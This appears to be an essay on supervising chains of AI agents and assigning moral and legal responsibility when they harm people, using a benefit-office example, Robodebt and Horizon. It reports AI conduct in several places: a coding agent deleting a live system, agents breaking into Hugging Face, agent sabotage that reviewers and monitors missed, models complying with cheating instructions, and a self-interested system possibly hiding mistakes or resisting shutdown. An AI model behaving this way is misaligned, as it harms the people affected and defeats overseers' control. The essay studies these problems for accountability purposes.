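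Actions that are each permitted may also cause harm in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore presents a request screen that links the proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined effect.

### How many agents one person can supervise

For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. Most ran between two and four, and eight usually ran three. All 14 found coordinating and monitoring the agents a burden. They overlooked agents that had stopped to ask a question, and one developer forgot what they had told an agent to do.

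The group then built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and which ones need attention, and tested it with 16 developers. With the dashboard, participants completed work 63% faster and supervised one more agent at peak. They didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The dashboard helped them keep up with the agents, but apparently didn't help them judge the agents' work.

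These numbers describe how many agents people choose to run, which may be more than they can reliably check. Tomašev and colleagues write that it is still crucial to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with few errors. The number is probably small if the expert has to read everything. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude Code takes about ten actions and writes 2,400 words for each instruction it receives. Reading that much takes about ten minutes at 238 words per minute, the average adult reading speed cited by Long and colleagues. Someone who supervises three agents would need about half an hour to read one round of their output, which the agents write in far less time.

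At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026 about the attack on Hugging Face, Chris Painter, the president of METR, said that agents often act too fast and do too much for humans to supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). He asked the government and companies to publish more about how well their safeguards work.

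Human supervision is impossible when hundreds of agents exchange tens of thousands of messages in three days. The benefit office, however, could read every file if it paid ten officials, so its obstacle to supervision is money.

People still need to be attentive when an AI monitor is in place, because someone has to act on its warnings. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

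### Ben Green's argument

Many laws and official policies nevertheless rely on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look legitimate without making them safer. If a rule relies on a human to catch errors, an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm that it would otherwise have had to reject, and both the agency and the vendor can escape responsibility for the harm.

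Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

One objection is that the evidence shows only that oversight fails under poor conditions. The advanced programmers caught more than half of the silent defects, and an official with the doctor's letter and 20 minutes would probably have caught B's error. Green could accept this objection, since his proposal allows human oversight wherever an agency can show that it works. But the objection supports oversight only in offices that provide good conditions.

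Another objection is that a weak check is better than none. An official who catches 14% of the wrong refusals still spares some sick people months without money. Whether this answers Green depends on what the office would have done without the official. If it would have used the same chain anyway, the official can only help. If the promise of human approval persuaded the ministry to allow the chain, that promise is partly responsible for the 86% of wrong refusals that get through. Green's argument is strongest in the second case, but an outsider often can't tell which case applies.

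Other critics of current practice want to keep the human approver but change the conditions of review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) holds that a human in the loop helps only if that person "can independently see into the loop". Gaudeul and colleagues want oversight to move from the individual reviewer to the organisation, which would set guidelines for overriding the AI, monitor the results of human and AI decisions together, and give reviewers data on their own performance and biases. Their position is similar to Green's, but he would demand the evidence before an agency adopts the system, while they put more weight on monitoring afterwards.

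### Alternatives to approving everything

The benefit office can use its officials' time differently. Suppose 140 of the day's 200 proposals are payments, one of them wrong, and 60 are refusals, three of them wrong. These are the same proportions as in the invented sampling example. Suppose also an official who reads a whole file always recognises a wrong decision, which is probably optimistic, judging by the programming study.

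| What officials read in full | Officials needed | Wrong decisions found per day, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 claims chosen at random | 1 | 0.4 on average |
| 21 refusals chosen at random | 1 | 1.1 on average |
| All 60 refusals | 3 | 3 |
| All 200 claims | 10 | 4 |

Selecting cases by stakes and reversibility makes the same official two and a half times as useful. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls for actions that are critical or hard to undo, and the practitioners in ITPro give similar advice. A refusal is hard to undo because an appeal can restore the money but can't make up for the months without it. The support for this approach comes from reasoning and arithmetic rather than experiments, and the arithmetic holds only if errors really are more common among refusals.

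The office can find that out through *random full review*. This is a poor way to catch errors, with about two a week in the table, but a statistically sound way to measure them. It also finds kinds of error that nobody thought to select for. None of the experiments above tested whether it makes approvers more careful with the rest of their cases.

An official can also *record a judgement before seeing the machine's*, for the same reason as agent D and the caseworkers who re-decide sampled claims. Dissanayake and colleagues mention related measures, called "cognitive forcing functions", which push people to think about a problem before or while an AI helps them, but their experiment didn't test any. The official has to read the file before recording a judgement, which limits this method to 21 claims a day, and it suits the random sample best.

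*Planted test cases* are proposals that the office deliberately makes wrong to see whether the official refuses them. They are a strong measuring tool because they show directly what share of errors an approver catches. The 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment came from such a test. The office would have to remove the planted cases before any letter went out, and vary them so that officials don't learn to look for one kind of error.

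Planted cases seem less useful for keeping people alert. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. If vigilance fades that quickly, the office would have to plant an error in almost every second case. However, the numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty. Feedback may work better. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, they resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, though practice could explain part of the improvement.

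If the office instead let each official write rules for which actions the agents may take without asking, it might block less overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action, although only 16 of the 94 participants in that comparison were in the group with rules.

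The last option is to *delegate fewer decisions*. Three officials could decide all 60 refusals from the files, and the chain would handle only the payments. No experiment described above tested this, but it would give the officials the evidence and time they need. No change to the approval screen can do that for one person with 200 cases. The chain would still wrongly pay one claim a day without anyone noticing, but the office may well prefer that to hiring seven more people.

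If the office can afford only one official, it could have a conventional program show the original doctor's letter next to every proposed refusal. At three minutes each, the 60 refusals would take 180 minutes, leaving 240 minutes, enough to read 12 files in full, chosen at random from all 200 claims. In the example claim, the official would then have seen the word "probably". The office could use planted cases to test whether three minutes is enough to notice such a word.

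## Whether anyone is morally responsible for what a chain decides

An official who has 200 cases a day and cannot see the doctor's letter deserves little blame for the refusal in the example claim. It is harder to say who deserves more. The engineers who set up agent B never saw this claim, the head of claims signed a general permission, and C's company assessed the summary it received. Each may have done roughly what people could expect of them, but a sick person still has no money. Some philosophers think nobody is to blame in such cases, and that learning machines have made these cases a serious moral problem.

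### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument concerns machines that go on learning while they work. In outline:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over the machine.
2. A machine that keeps learning changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
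3. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for some of what such machines do.

He expected the gap to widen, because people will not give up machines that do work simpler programs can't do.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of its building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer could not have foreseen the delay, because the lift had since changed its own settings. It also cannot remove all such errors, because the lift learns by trial and error.

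Matthias also considers having a human expert check everything the machine does. He objects that people build cancer-diagnosing machines for places with no such expert, and that nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. The benefit office faces a milder version of this problem, since officials who read every file would hardly need the chain.

The second premise doesn't quite fit today's agents. The language model behind an agent normally learns during training and then stays the same until the provider replaces it, so the office can test the model it will use. But it can't test the model on every letter a doctor might write, and the model's output is partly random, so the office still can't predict what B will do with a particular letter.

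Whether this excuses the office depends on how much the first premise requires people to know. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but is still to blame if it bites one. The office couldn't know that B would misread this letter, but it could have known that summaries tend to lose words like "probably". Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote, writing that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors and doesn't help to settle who is responsible. This seems to dismiss error rates too quickly. An error rate can't show who is to blame for one mistake, but an office that knows the rate, or could easily have measured it, has a duty to look for the mistakes.

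The argument is stronger for errors that occur even though everyone took reasonable care. Matthias points out that such cases are not new. If a technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, and it falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. A chain that processes thousands of claims could produce many more such accidents, and each one harms a claimant more than losing the vehicle harms anyone.

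### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Eight years before Matthias, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave a different explanation of why nobody answers for harm done by computers. In her account, people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action. She described four barriers to accountability, which make the cause or the fault hard to see, or let those at fault avoid answering for it. The barriers come from how people make, sell and use software, so people could lower them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) updated the four barriers for machine learning.

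**Many hands.** When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to tell whose contribution caused the harm. This can happen without computers. Suppose three caseworkers vote on a claim, and the office may refuse it only if the claimant can work ten hours and this is enough to rule out the benefit.

| | Can the claimant work ten hours? | Do ten hours rule out the benefit? | Own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
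| Caseworker 1 | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Caseworker 2 | Yes | No | Pay |
| Caseworker 3 | No | Yes | Pay |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

If the office follows the majority on each question, it refuses the claim, although two of the three caseworkers would have paid. Those two can say that they opposed refusing, and the third can say that their single vote did not decide the outcome. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) distinguishes this gap, in which a group is responsible but no member is, from the one that Matthias described. It also reports Braham and van Hees's result that, in settings like this one, the only way to avoid both a gap and what they call "fragmentation" of responsibility is to let one person determine the outcome. The result concerns votes on linked questions, not chains of summaries, but it suggests that an office that divides a decision should expect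 responsibility for it to be divided too.

Chains raise this barrier because nobody may know in advance who will contribute to a decision. If A picks a translation agent from a marketplace, the translator's maker contributes to a decision at an office it has never heard of. Cooper and colleagues note that the ready-made models inside such systems are also the work of many hands. They consider it technically possible to trace the harm in such cases. A good trace would lower this barrier more than the other three.

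Programmers used to excuse bugs as an unavoidable part of software. The excuse is more plausible for machine learning, where some wrong answers are normal. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its developers can say that any given mistake falls within the 6% they expected. In a chain of agents, some errors don't come from any single agent, so each provider can also show that its own agent passed its tests.

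Once people can say that the computer did it, they tend to stop looking for a responsible person. Nissenbaum compared this with blaming the bullet for a shooting. An agent is a more convincing scapegoat than a bullet because it seems to make choices. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) objects for this reason to the claim that OpenAI's agents "went rogue" when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had told them to pursue advanced attacks, made the model less likely to refuse hacking tasks, and relied on a barrier that failed. In a chain, a company can also blame another company's agent, and the people who set up either agent may escape attention.

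Software companies own and profit from their programs but disclaim responsibility for the consequences in their terms of use. A chain that spans several companies has such terms at every point where it passes from one company to another. Matthias now seems to regard this kind of power as the main obstacle to closing the responsibility gap. He told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore rules.

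### Replies to the gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. People who suffer harm look for someone to blame, but they also ask for reasons and demand that someone put things right, and these demands can make sense even where blame does not. In the example claim, the office must therefore correct the decision and repair B, whether or not anyone is at fault. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes Tigard's proposal as forward-looking corrective responsibility.

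Matthias could accept all this and still insist that the claimant has nobody to resent. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon argue that the debate continues an older dispute about how much "reactive attitudes" such as resentment matter. People who think responsibility is mainly about deserving resentment or gratitude will see a real loss where nobody deserves either, while those who think it is mainly about giving answers and making repairs will see a much smaller one.

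In 2021, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divided the responsibility gap into four kinds, according to what is missing in each. *The Accountability Horizon* also cites their work.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone it is fair to blame | Everyone took reasonable care and B still made the error |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part in the harm | The official can't say why the proposal seemed right |
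| Public accountability | A public body that can explain itself to citizens | The office has no access to C's records |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties beforehand and want to fulfil them | Nobody has the job of comparing summaries with letters |

Matthias's argument is about the first row. The office could close the other three gaps with a better log, a better contract and a clearer job description, which would also make the first gap rarer. Once somebody has the job of comparing summaries with letters, an error that gets through will more often be that person's fault, or the fault of whoever gave them too little time.

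Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had earlier developed a standard for designing such systems, *meaningful human control* (2018), which has two conditions. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

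Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, so a chain that pays simple claims without approval might satisfy both, but the official's approval doesn't satisfy them. In the example, the chain fails the tracking condition. The office wants to treat uncertain medical evidence with care, but the chain can't respond to uncertainty that B has deleted. The chain also fails the tracing condition if the head of claims signed A's token without knowing that summarising can remove a doctor's doubts, because she then doesn't understand the system well enough. The two conditions are more useful before the office starts using the chain than after the refusal. If the chain fails them, the office shouldn't use it, and it is fair to blame anyone who uses it anyway.

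### Responsibility without fault

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI creates too many responsible people rather than too few. His claim is about *answerability*, where others can reasonably ask a person to justify what they did. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

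Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every precaution runs over a child. He is not to blame, but it would be appalling if he called it bad luck and drove on. The child's parents can expect him to acknowledge his part, explain what happened and assure them that he took care. Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason does not vanish when someone fails to act on it. If a parent had good reason to take the children to the beach today but couldn't, the parent should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver had an obligation to keep pedestrians safe, and now that he has failed to meet it, the next best thing includes giving the family an answer.

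Kiener then applies this to harm with several causes. In one example, an engineer has designed a car to speed up when the road looks clear, and its owner has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the sensors misread a gap in the fog as a clear road, the car speeds up, and the tyres lose their grip, causing a crash. Neither the design nor the tyres would have caused it alone. Kiener considers both people answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when someone else is also responsible. A smaller contribution may weaken the duty to answer but doesn't remove it.

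By this standard, the claimant could demand answers from the engineers who wrote B's instruction, the head of claims, the people in charge of C and the official. The standard also helps when B and C are both at fault and correcting only one of them would not have prevented the refusal, so failure attribution may find no cause. Kiener would hold the people behind both agents answerable if both faults contributed to the refusal. If C's fault did not contribute, and would have caused the refusal only if B had worked correctly, C's makers would not have to answer for this refusal.

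Answerability fills only part of the responsibility gap that worried Matthias. Someone can owe an explanation without deserving blame, so the first row of the table can stay empty. Kiener also admits that an abundance of responsible people is hard to deal with in practice. For example, if four people each owe the claimant an answer, each can suggest that the claimant ask the others first.

An earlier proposal, in Kiener's *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?*, could help here. It holds that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system causes by declaring that they are, before or after the harm, much as they can give permission by consenting. For example, when the head of claims approves the chain, she could declare that she will answer for every refusal it produces, so that claimants know whom to ask. The declaration has to be voluntary, because an office that forced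 an official to sign it would only have found someone to blame, and it has to come from someone who can change the chain.

A few philosophers see advantages in a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, by John Danaher, starts from choices in which every option wrongs someone and which burden whoever has to make them. Leaving such a choice to a machine could spare people that burden. The argument might apply to a hospital with too few beds, though relatives might still want a person to answer to them. It doesn't apply to the example claim, because misreading a letter isn't a choice between wrongs.

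### Three answers for chains of agents

Most of this debate is about one machine and the people around it. Recent writers disagree about what to do when agents pass work to one another.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that responsibility always stays with humans, however capable the system is. He writes that making a commitment means occupying a position in which others can challenge you, penalise you and withdraw their trust. A language model produces text but doesn't occupy such a position, and no test of its abilities could show that it does. He leaves open whether future institutions could create such a position for AI systems. In the example claim, no human reads anything between the doctor's letter and the official's screen, so in his view the office remains responsible for everything that happens in between.

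By contrast, Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour, and that whoever receives something decides whether to accept it. C is therefore responsible for accepting B's summary, A for accepting C's assessment, and the official for accepting the proposal. Burgess would extend responsibility to AI agents where tracing it to a person becomes impractical.

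Burgess's principle is useful in practice because it gives C's designers a reason to make C reject vague summaries. But it works badly as a rule for blame, since a recipient can refuse only what it can recognise as wrong. It also puts a heavy burden on whoever is last in the chain, who in the example is the official with the least information. Burgess adds that an agent's owner has "ultimate responsibility" for it, which brings him closer to Fenoglio than his starting point suggests.

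Holding an agent itself responsible would also change little, as DeBardeleben explains. A human employee who considers hiding a problem knows they could lose their job. An AI system has no career or reputation to protect, so the consequences fall on the people around it. Engineers could try to build a system that cares about its own future, but it might then conceal its mistakes or resist being switched off. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes a better case for holding AI agents accountable where no owner can be found, perhaps because the owner has died or hides behind shell companies. That case does not apply here, because the benefit office and C's company are easy to find.

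The third answer is to oversee what happens between the agents. In an article on "coordination transparency" in the journal *AI and Society* (2026), Bohr argues that explaining single outputs to people is the wrong tool when behaviour emerges from many agents working together. He proposes logging the agents' interactions, monitoring live how they coordinate, providing ways to intervene while they work, and limiting what they may do. The office could monitor how often words expressing doubt disappear between B's input and its output, and pause the chain when the rate rises. It could also forbid C from assessing anyone on the basis of a summary alone.

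Bohr's proposal is compatible with Fenoglio's view, because people have to set the limits and respond to the alarms. It also weakens the excuse of ignorance, because an office with a live count of lost doubts can't claim that it had no way of knowing. An office that could have had such a count but chose not to is in much the same position. The most defensible combination seems to be that people remain responsible and that their responsibility includes a duty to watch the handoffs.

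### Crumple zones and accountability sinks

These arguments are about who deserves blame, which is a separate question from who gets it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* (2019) for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Such a person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

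One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which many people blamed the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. In the example claim, the official's screen shows D's finding that the proposal is consistent, which can mislead in a similar way. The finding means that the proposal matches the summary, but the official can easily take it to mean that the claimant can work.

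Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, see the same pattern in a failure at Amazon in December 2025. In their account, the company's coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a fault but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called the outage "user error" because an engineer had broader permissions than appropriate. The account relies partly on a blog, so the details are uncertain. Amazon's explanation may be partly right, since somebody granted those permissions, but it leaves out the people who designed an agent that could delete a live system without asking.

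Medsker and Virmani add that people in this position do unseen work before anything fails. If the official quietly corrects 20 bad proposals a week, the office's figures will make the chain look reliable. When the official misses one, they take all the blame without having received any credit for the corrections.

Dan Davies, an economist, describes what looks like the opposite problem in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). In what he calls an *accountability sink*, a rule or system makes the decision, so the people affected can't reach anyone who is able to change it. When an airline cancels a flight, a passenger can shout at the employee at the gate, but that employee can't reinstate the flight or pass the complaint to the people who set the policy. Those people therefore don't learn that the policy is bad.

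| | Moral crumple zone | Accountability sink |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant meets | A person who takes the blame | People who can't change anything |
| What the official can say | "I approved it" | "The system proposed it" |
| Whom it protects | The designers and managers of the chain | Whoever set the policy |
| What would help | Blame in proportion to control | A named person who can change the chain and must hear complaints |

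Both can happen in the same case. After a complaint, the office may reprimand the official for approving the refusal, while the claimant still can't reach anyone who knows how B writes its summaries. The reprimand makes the second problem worse, because the office can regard the matter as closed. If the office then lets an agent answer complaints, even the official will no longer hear them.

An approver is a crumple zone only when they get more blame than their control over the decision warrants. An official who had the doctor's letter on the screen, enough time to read it and the freedom to refuse, but who approved without looking, deserves a good share of the blame.

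### Dishonesty by delegation

In the cases so far, the people involved meant well but lacked knowledge. Someone can also delegate a task because they would rather not know how it gets done. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this with more than 8,000 participants.

In the main task, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others let a machine report for them and chose how to instruct it within one of three systems.

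| Who reports the rolls | What the participant does | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each roll | About 95% |
| A machine that follows rules | Specifies what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Chooses honest or dishonest examples | About half |
| A machine that pursues a goal | Sets a dial between accuracy and profit | 12% to 16% |

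The form of the instruction made a very large difference. To cheat with rules, a participant had to tell the machine to report a one as a six, which is plainly a lie. With the dial, participants could get the same dishonest result by asking for more profit, without ever spelling out the lie.

In other experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language to either a language model or another person. They didn't consistently request more cheating from models than from people. But when told to cheat as much as possible, most people refused, while the models mostly complied. Explicitly forbidding cheating in the specific task reduced the models' cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. Organisations that delegate work to a model can therefore lose a safeguard they seldom think about, which is that a subordinate may refuse to cheat.

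The stakes in these experiments were small, no identifiable person lost anything, and the participants were not officials. None of the experiments used a chain, and newer models may refuse more often. The results still matter for Matthias's first premise. Suppose the head of claims tells A to "keep spending within the budget", and A turns this into instructions that lead C to read doubtful evidence strictly. The head of claims doesn't know how A saved the money and never ordered anyone to refuse sick people. If she avoided finding out, her ignorance is no excuse. Agents receive their instructions mostly as goals, and instructions in this form produced the most dishonesty in the experiments, so an investigator should look closely at how the office worded the goal.

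### Robodebt

Two public inquiries examined harm from older systems that followed fixed rules. Such systems don't learn, so by Matthias's argument they should leave no responsibility gap. In both cases, it still took years for the public to learn who had done what.

Australia's government introduced the scheme now known as Robodebt in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose their job, correctly report no income for the other 13 fortnights and receive benefits. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight they were out of work. Unless they could prove otherwise,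 they received a demand for money. The government wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

The Royal Commission that reported in 2023 found human choices behind the scheme. Officials received advice in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, but the proposal to the cabinet omitted this advice. The Commission found that the responsible minister had allowed the cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. Staff had previously checked discrepancies with employers, but the scheme removed most of this work and left recipients to disprove the debts. When a tribunal ruled against individual debts, the department did not appeal, so the rulings attracted little attention and the scheme went on.

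Part of this would apply unchanged to a chain of agents. People decide whether to introduce the chain, what to tell ministers about it, how much staff checking to remove and what to do when a tribunal objects. None of these choices depends on whether the system follows fixed rules.

In Robodebt, somebody chose the averaging method, and anyone who knew about it could show with one example that it was wrong. Suppose instead that an agent with the goal of finding overpayments had adopted averaging on its own, as a quick way to fill in missing data, and used it only in some cases. No official would have chosen the method, no legal adviser would have seen it, and no single rule would explain all the wrong debts. An inquiry could still criticise the people who set the goal and never checked how the agent pursued it, but failing to check is usually a lesser fault than going ahead against legal advice.

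### The Post Office and Horizon

From 1999, sub-postmasters, who run local Post Office branches in Britain, had to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Errors in the system could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up the apparent shortfalls, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. British courts convicted more than 900 people on the basis of Horizon data.

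Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. The volume deals mainly with the victims' suffering and compensation, but he also concluded that senior and less senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the older version of Horizon could make errors. He wrote that, for all practical purposes, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

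The sub-postmasters were an extreme case of a moral crumple zone. They used the system and were contractually responsible for losses, but they could not examine how it worked. Some recalled the Post Office's helpline telling them that nobody else had such problems. They therefore had reason to suspect their own bookkeeping, while the Post Office could have seen that the complaints were similar.

This finding would carry over to a chain almost entirely, because it concerns what people did after receiving warnings. A benefit office that hears from 50 claimants that its letters misquote their doctors knows enough to stop and check, whether or not it understands how B works. If it goes on refusing claims, its managers are to blame for every similar refusal that follows, even if nobody was to blame for the first one.

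A chain would make it easier to explain the warnings away. An expert can often prove that an accounting program has a bug by repeating the steps that produced it. B's errors may not reappear on a rerun, so the office could conclude that a claimant who complains is mistaken. An inquiry would have to ask whether anyone ordered repeated runs and compared the complaints with one another, who saw the results, and how many refusals went out afterwards.

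## Who is liable in law when a chain causes harm

To get compensation, the claimant only has to prove what the law requires against somebody who can pay, not settle who deserves blame. They may not need even that to get the refused benefit itself, because a tribunal can order payment on appeal without asking whether anyone was careless. Liability matters for losses that the late payment doesn't cover, such as a flat the claimant lost in the meantime. It also determines what the office can recover from C's company.

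In a June 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan argues that the law is not ready for chains of agents because current rules assume one agent with one identifiable developer. In her example, company X's agent hands part of a task to company Y's agent, which calls company Z's agent. The harm comes from how the three interact, not from any single output. The agents found one another while they worked, so no person chose this combination.

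### What the claimant has to prove

| Route | What the claimant must prove | What makes it hard with X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A company owed them a duty of care, took too little care, and so caused a loss that the law recognises | Each company can show that its own agent passed its tests |
| Product liability | A product was defective and the defect caused the harm | It is unclear which product was defective and who assembled it |
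| Agency law | Whoever did the harm was acting for the company | Nobody at X asked Z's agent to do anything |
| Joint liability | Several defendants are liable for the same harm | The claimant must first connect each of them to the harm |

Srinivasan says little about negligence, although negligence law may fit her example best. No human chose Z's agent, but somebody at X decided to let X's agent choose its own helpers, and a claimant can argue that this decision was careless. Courts generally ask whether a company should have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact sequence of events.

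Causation is harder. The California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis explains that carelessness must be both the actual and the "proximate" cause, meaning roughly that the harm would not have happened without it and is closely enough connected to it. If Z's agent would have caused the same harm however careful X had been, X has a good defence. Courts in many countries also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and claims against public bodies. The benefit claimant's negligence claim might therefore fail even with a perfect log.

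US courts have a product liability doctrine for products assembled from other companies' parts. Srinivasan points out that it assumes fixed parts, and asks whether X can be the "assembler" of something its agent put together on its own. Courts also disagree on a prior question, whether software is a product at all. A federal judge in Florida treated the companion chatbot app Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, Observer reports. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeal, so the ruling set no precedent. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

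Under agency law, employers are liable for what their staff do at work. Srinivasan argues that this rule fails when agents call other companies' agents, because nobody authorised the particular action. But lawyers use the word "agent" differently from engineers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of its user. X therefore can't argue that its software exceeded its authority. This approach works well for one tool with one user, but it is less clear whose instrument Z's agent is when Z runs it, Y's agent called it, and X's customer wanted the result.

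Srinivasan's strongest point is about the evidence needed for joint liability. Without a record of what passed between the agents, the claimant can't connect each company to the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing the fault. Existing law can hold all three companies in her example liable, but a claimant with no log may be unable to use it.

### The plea that the AI acted alone

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. He took the airline to a Canadian small-claims tribunal. He had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the information was wrong or misleading, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result (Lenczner Slaght, 2024).

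Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reports that the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* adds that the tribunal didn't expect visitors to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

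By the same reasoning, the benefit office is responsible for the letter that E drafts. But Moffatt provides little guidance on whether C's company is liable. Apparently neither side presented evidence about who had designed or programmed the chatbot, so the tribunal never had to divide responsibility between an airline and its supplier. As a small-claims decision, Moffatt also doesn't bind other courts.

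California has turned the tribunal's answer into a statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

AB 316's wording stops X, Y and Z from arguing that "the agent did it", because each developed an AI system that the claimant blames, though Srinivasan objects that the law doesn't specify which of several companies loses this defence. The real gap is in the arguments they can still make. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), a defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and about the fault of "any other person or entity". X can therefore argue that Z tested its agent badly, and Z can argue that Y sent it nonsense. None of them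 can assign part of the fault to the software, which is presumably neither a person nor an entity.

AB 316 does not specify whether each company owes the whole sum or only a share, or who must prove what happened at the handoffs. If X, Y and Z blame one another and nobody has a complete log, the claimant may be unable to prove that any of them caused the harm, and all three could avoid liability without arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

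### The supplier as its customer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether people can sue the company behind a tool that someone else used to make decisions about them. Derek Mobley and other rejected job applicants say that the AI screening tools Workday sells to employers discriminated against them. Workday says in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* that the claims are false, its tools don't make hiring decisions, and its customers keep full control.

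In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the applicants argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, meaning a company acting on their behalf. According to Proskauer's *Job Applicant’s Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional role of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview. An employer can't escape liability by delegating hiring this way, as Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* notes, and the agent can also be liable.

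Lin went further on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she held that an agent like Workday is liable for its own conduct under California's employment discrimination law, whether or not its customers are liable. In a chain, such a rule would let a claimant sue the company in the middle without first winning against the company at the end.

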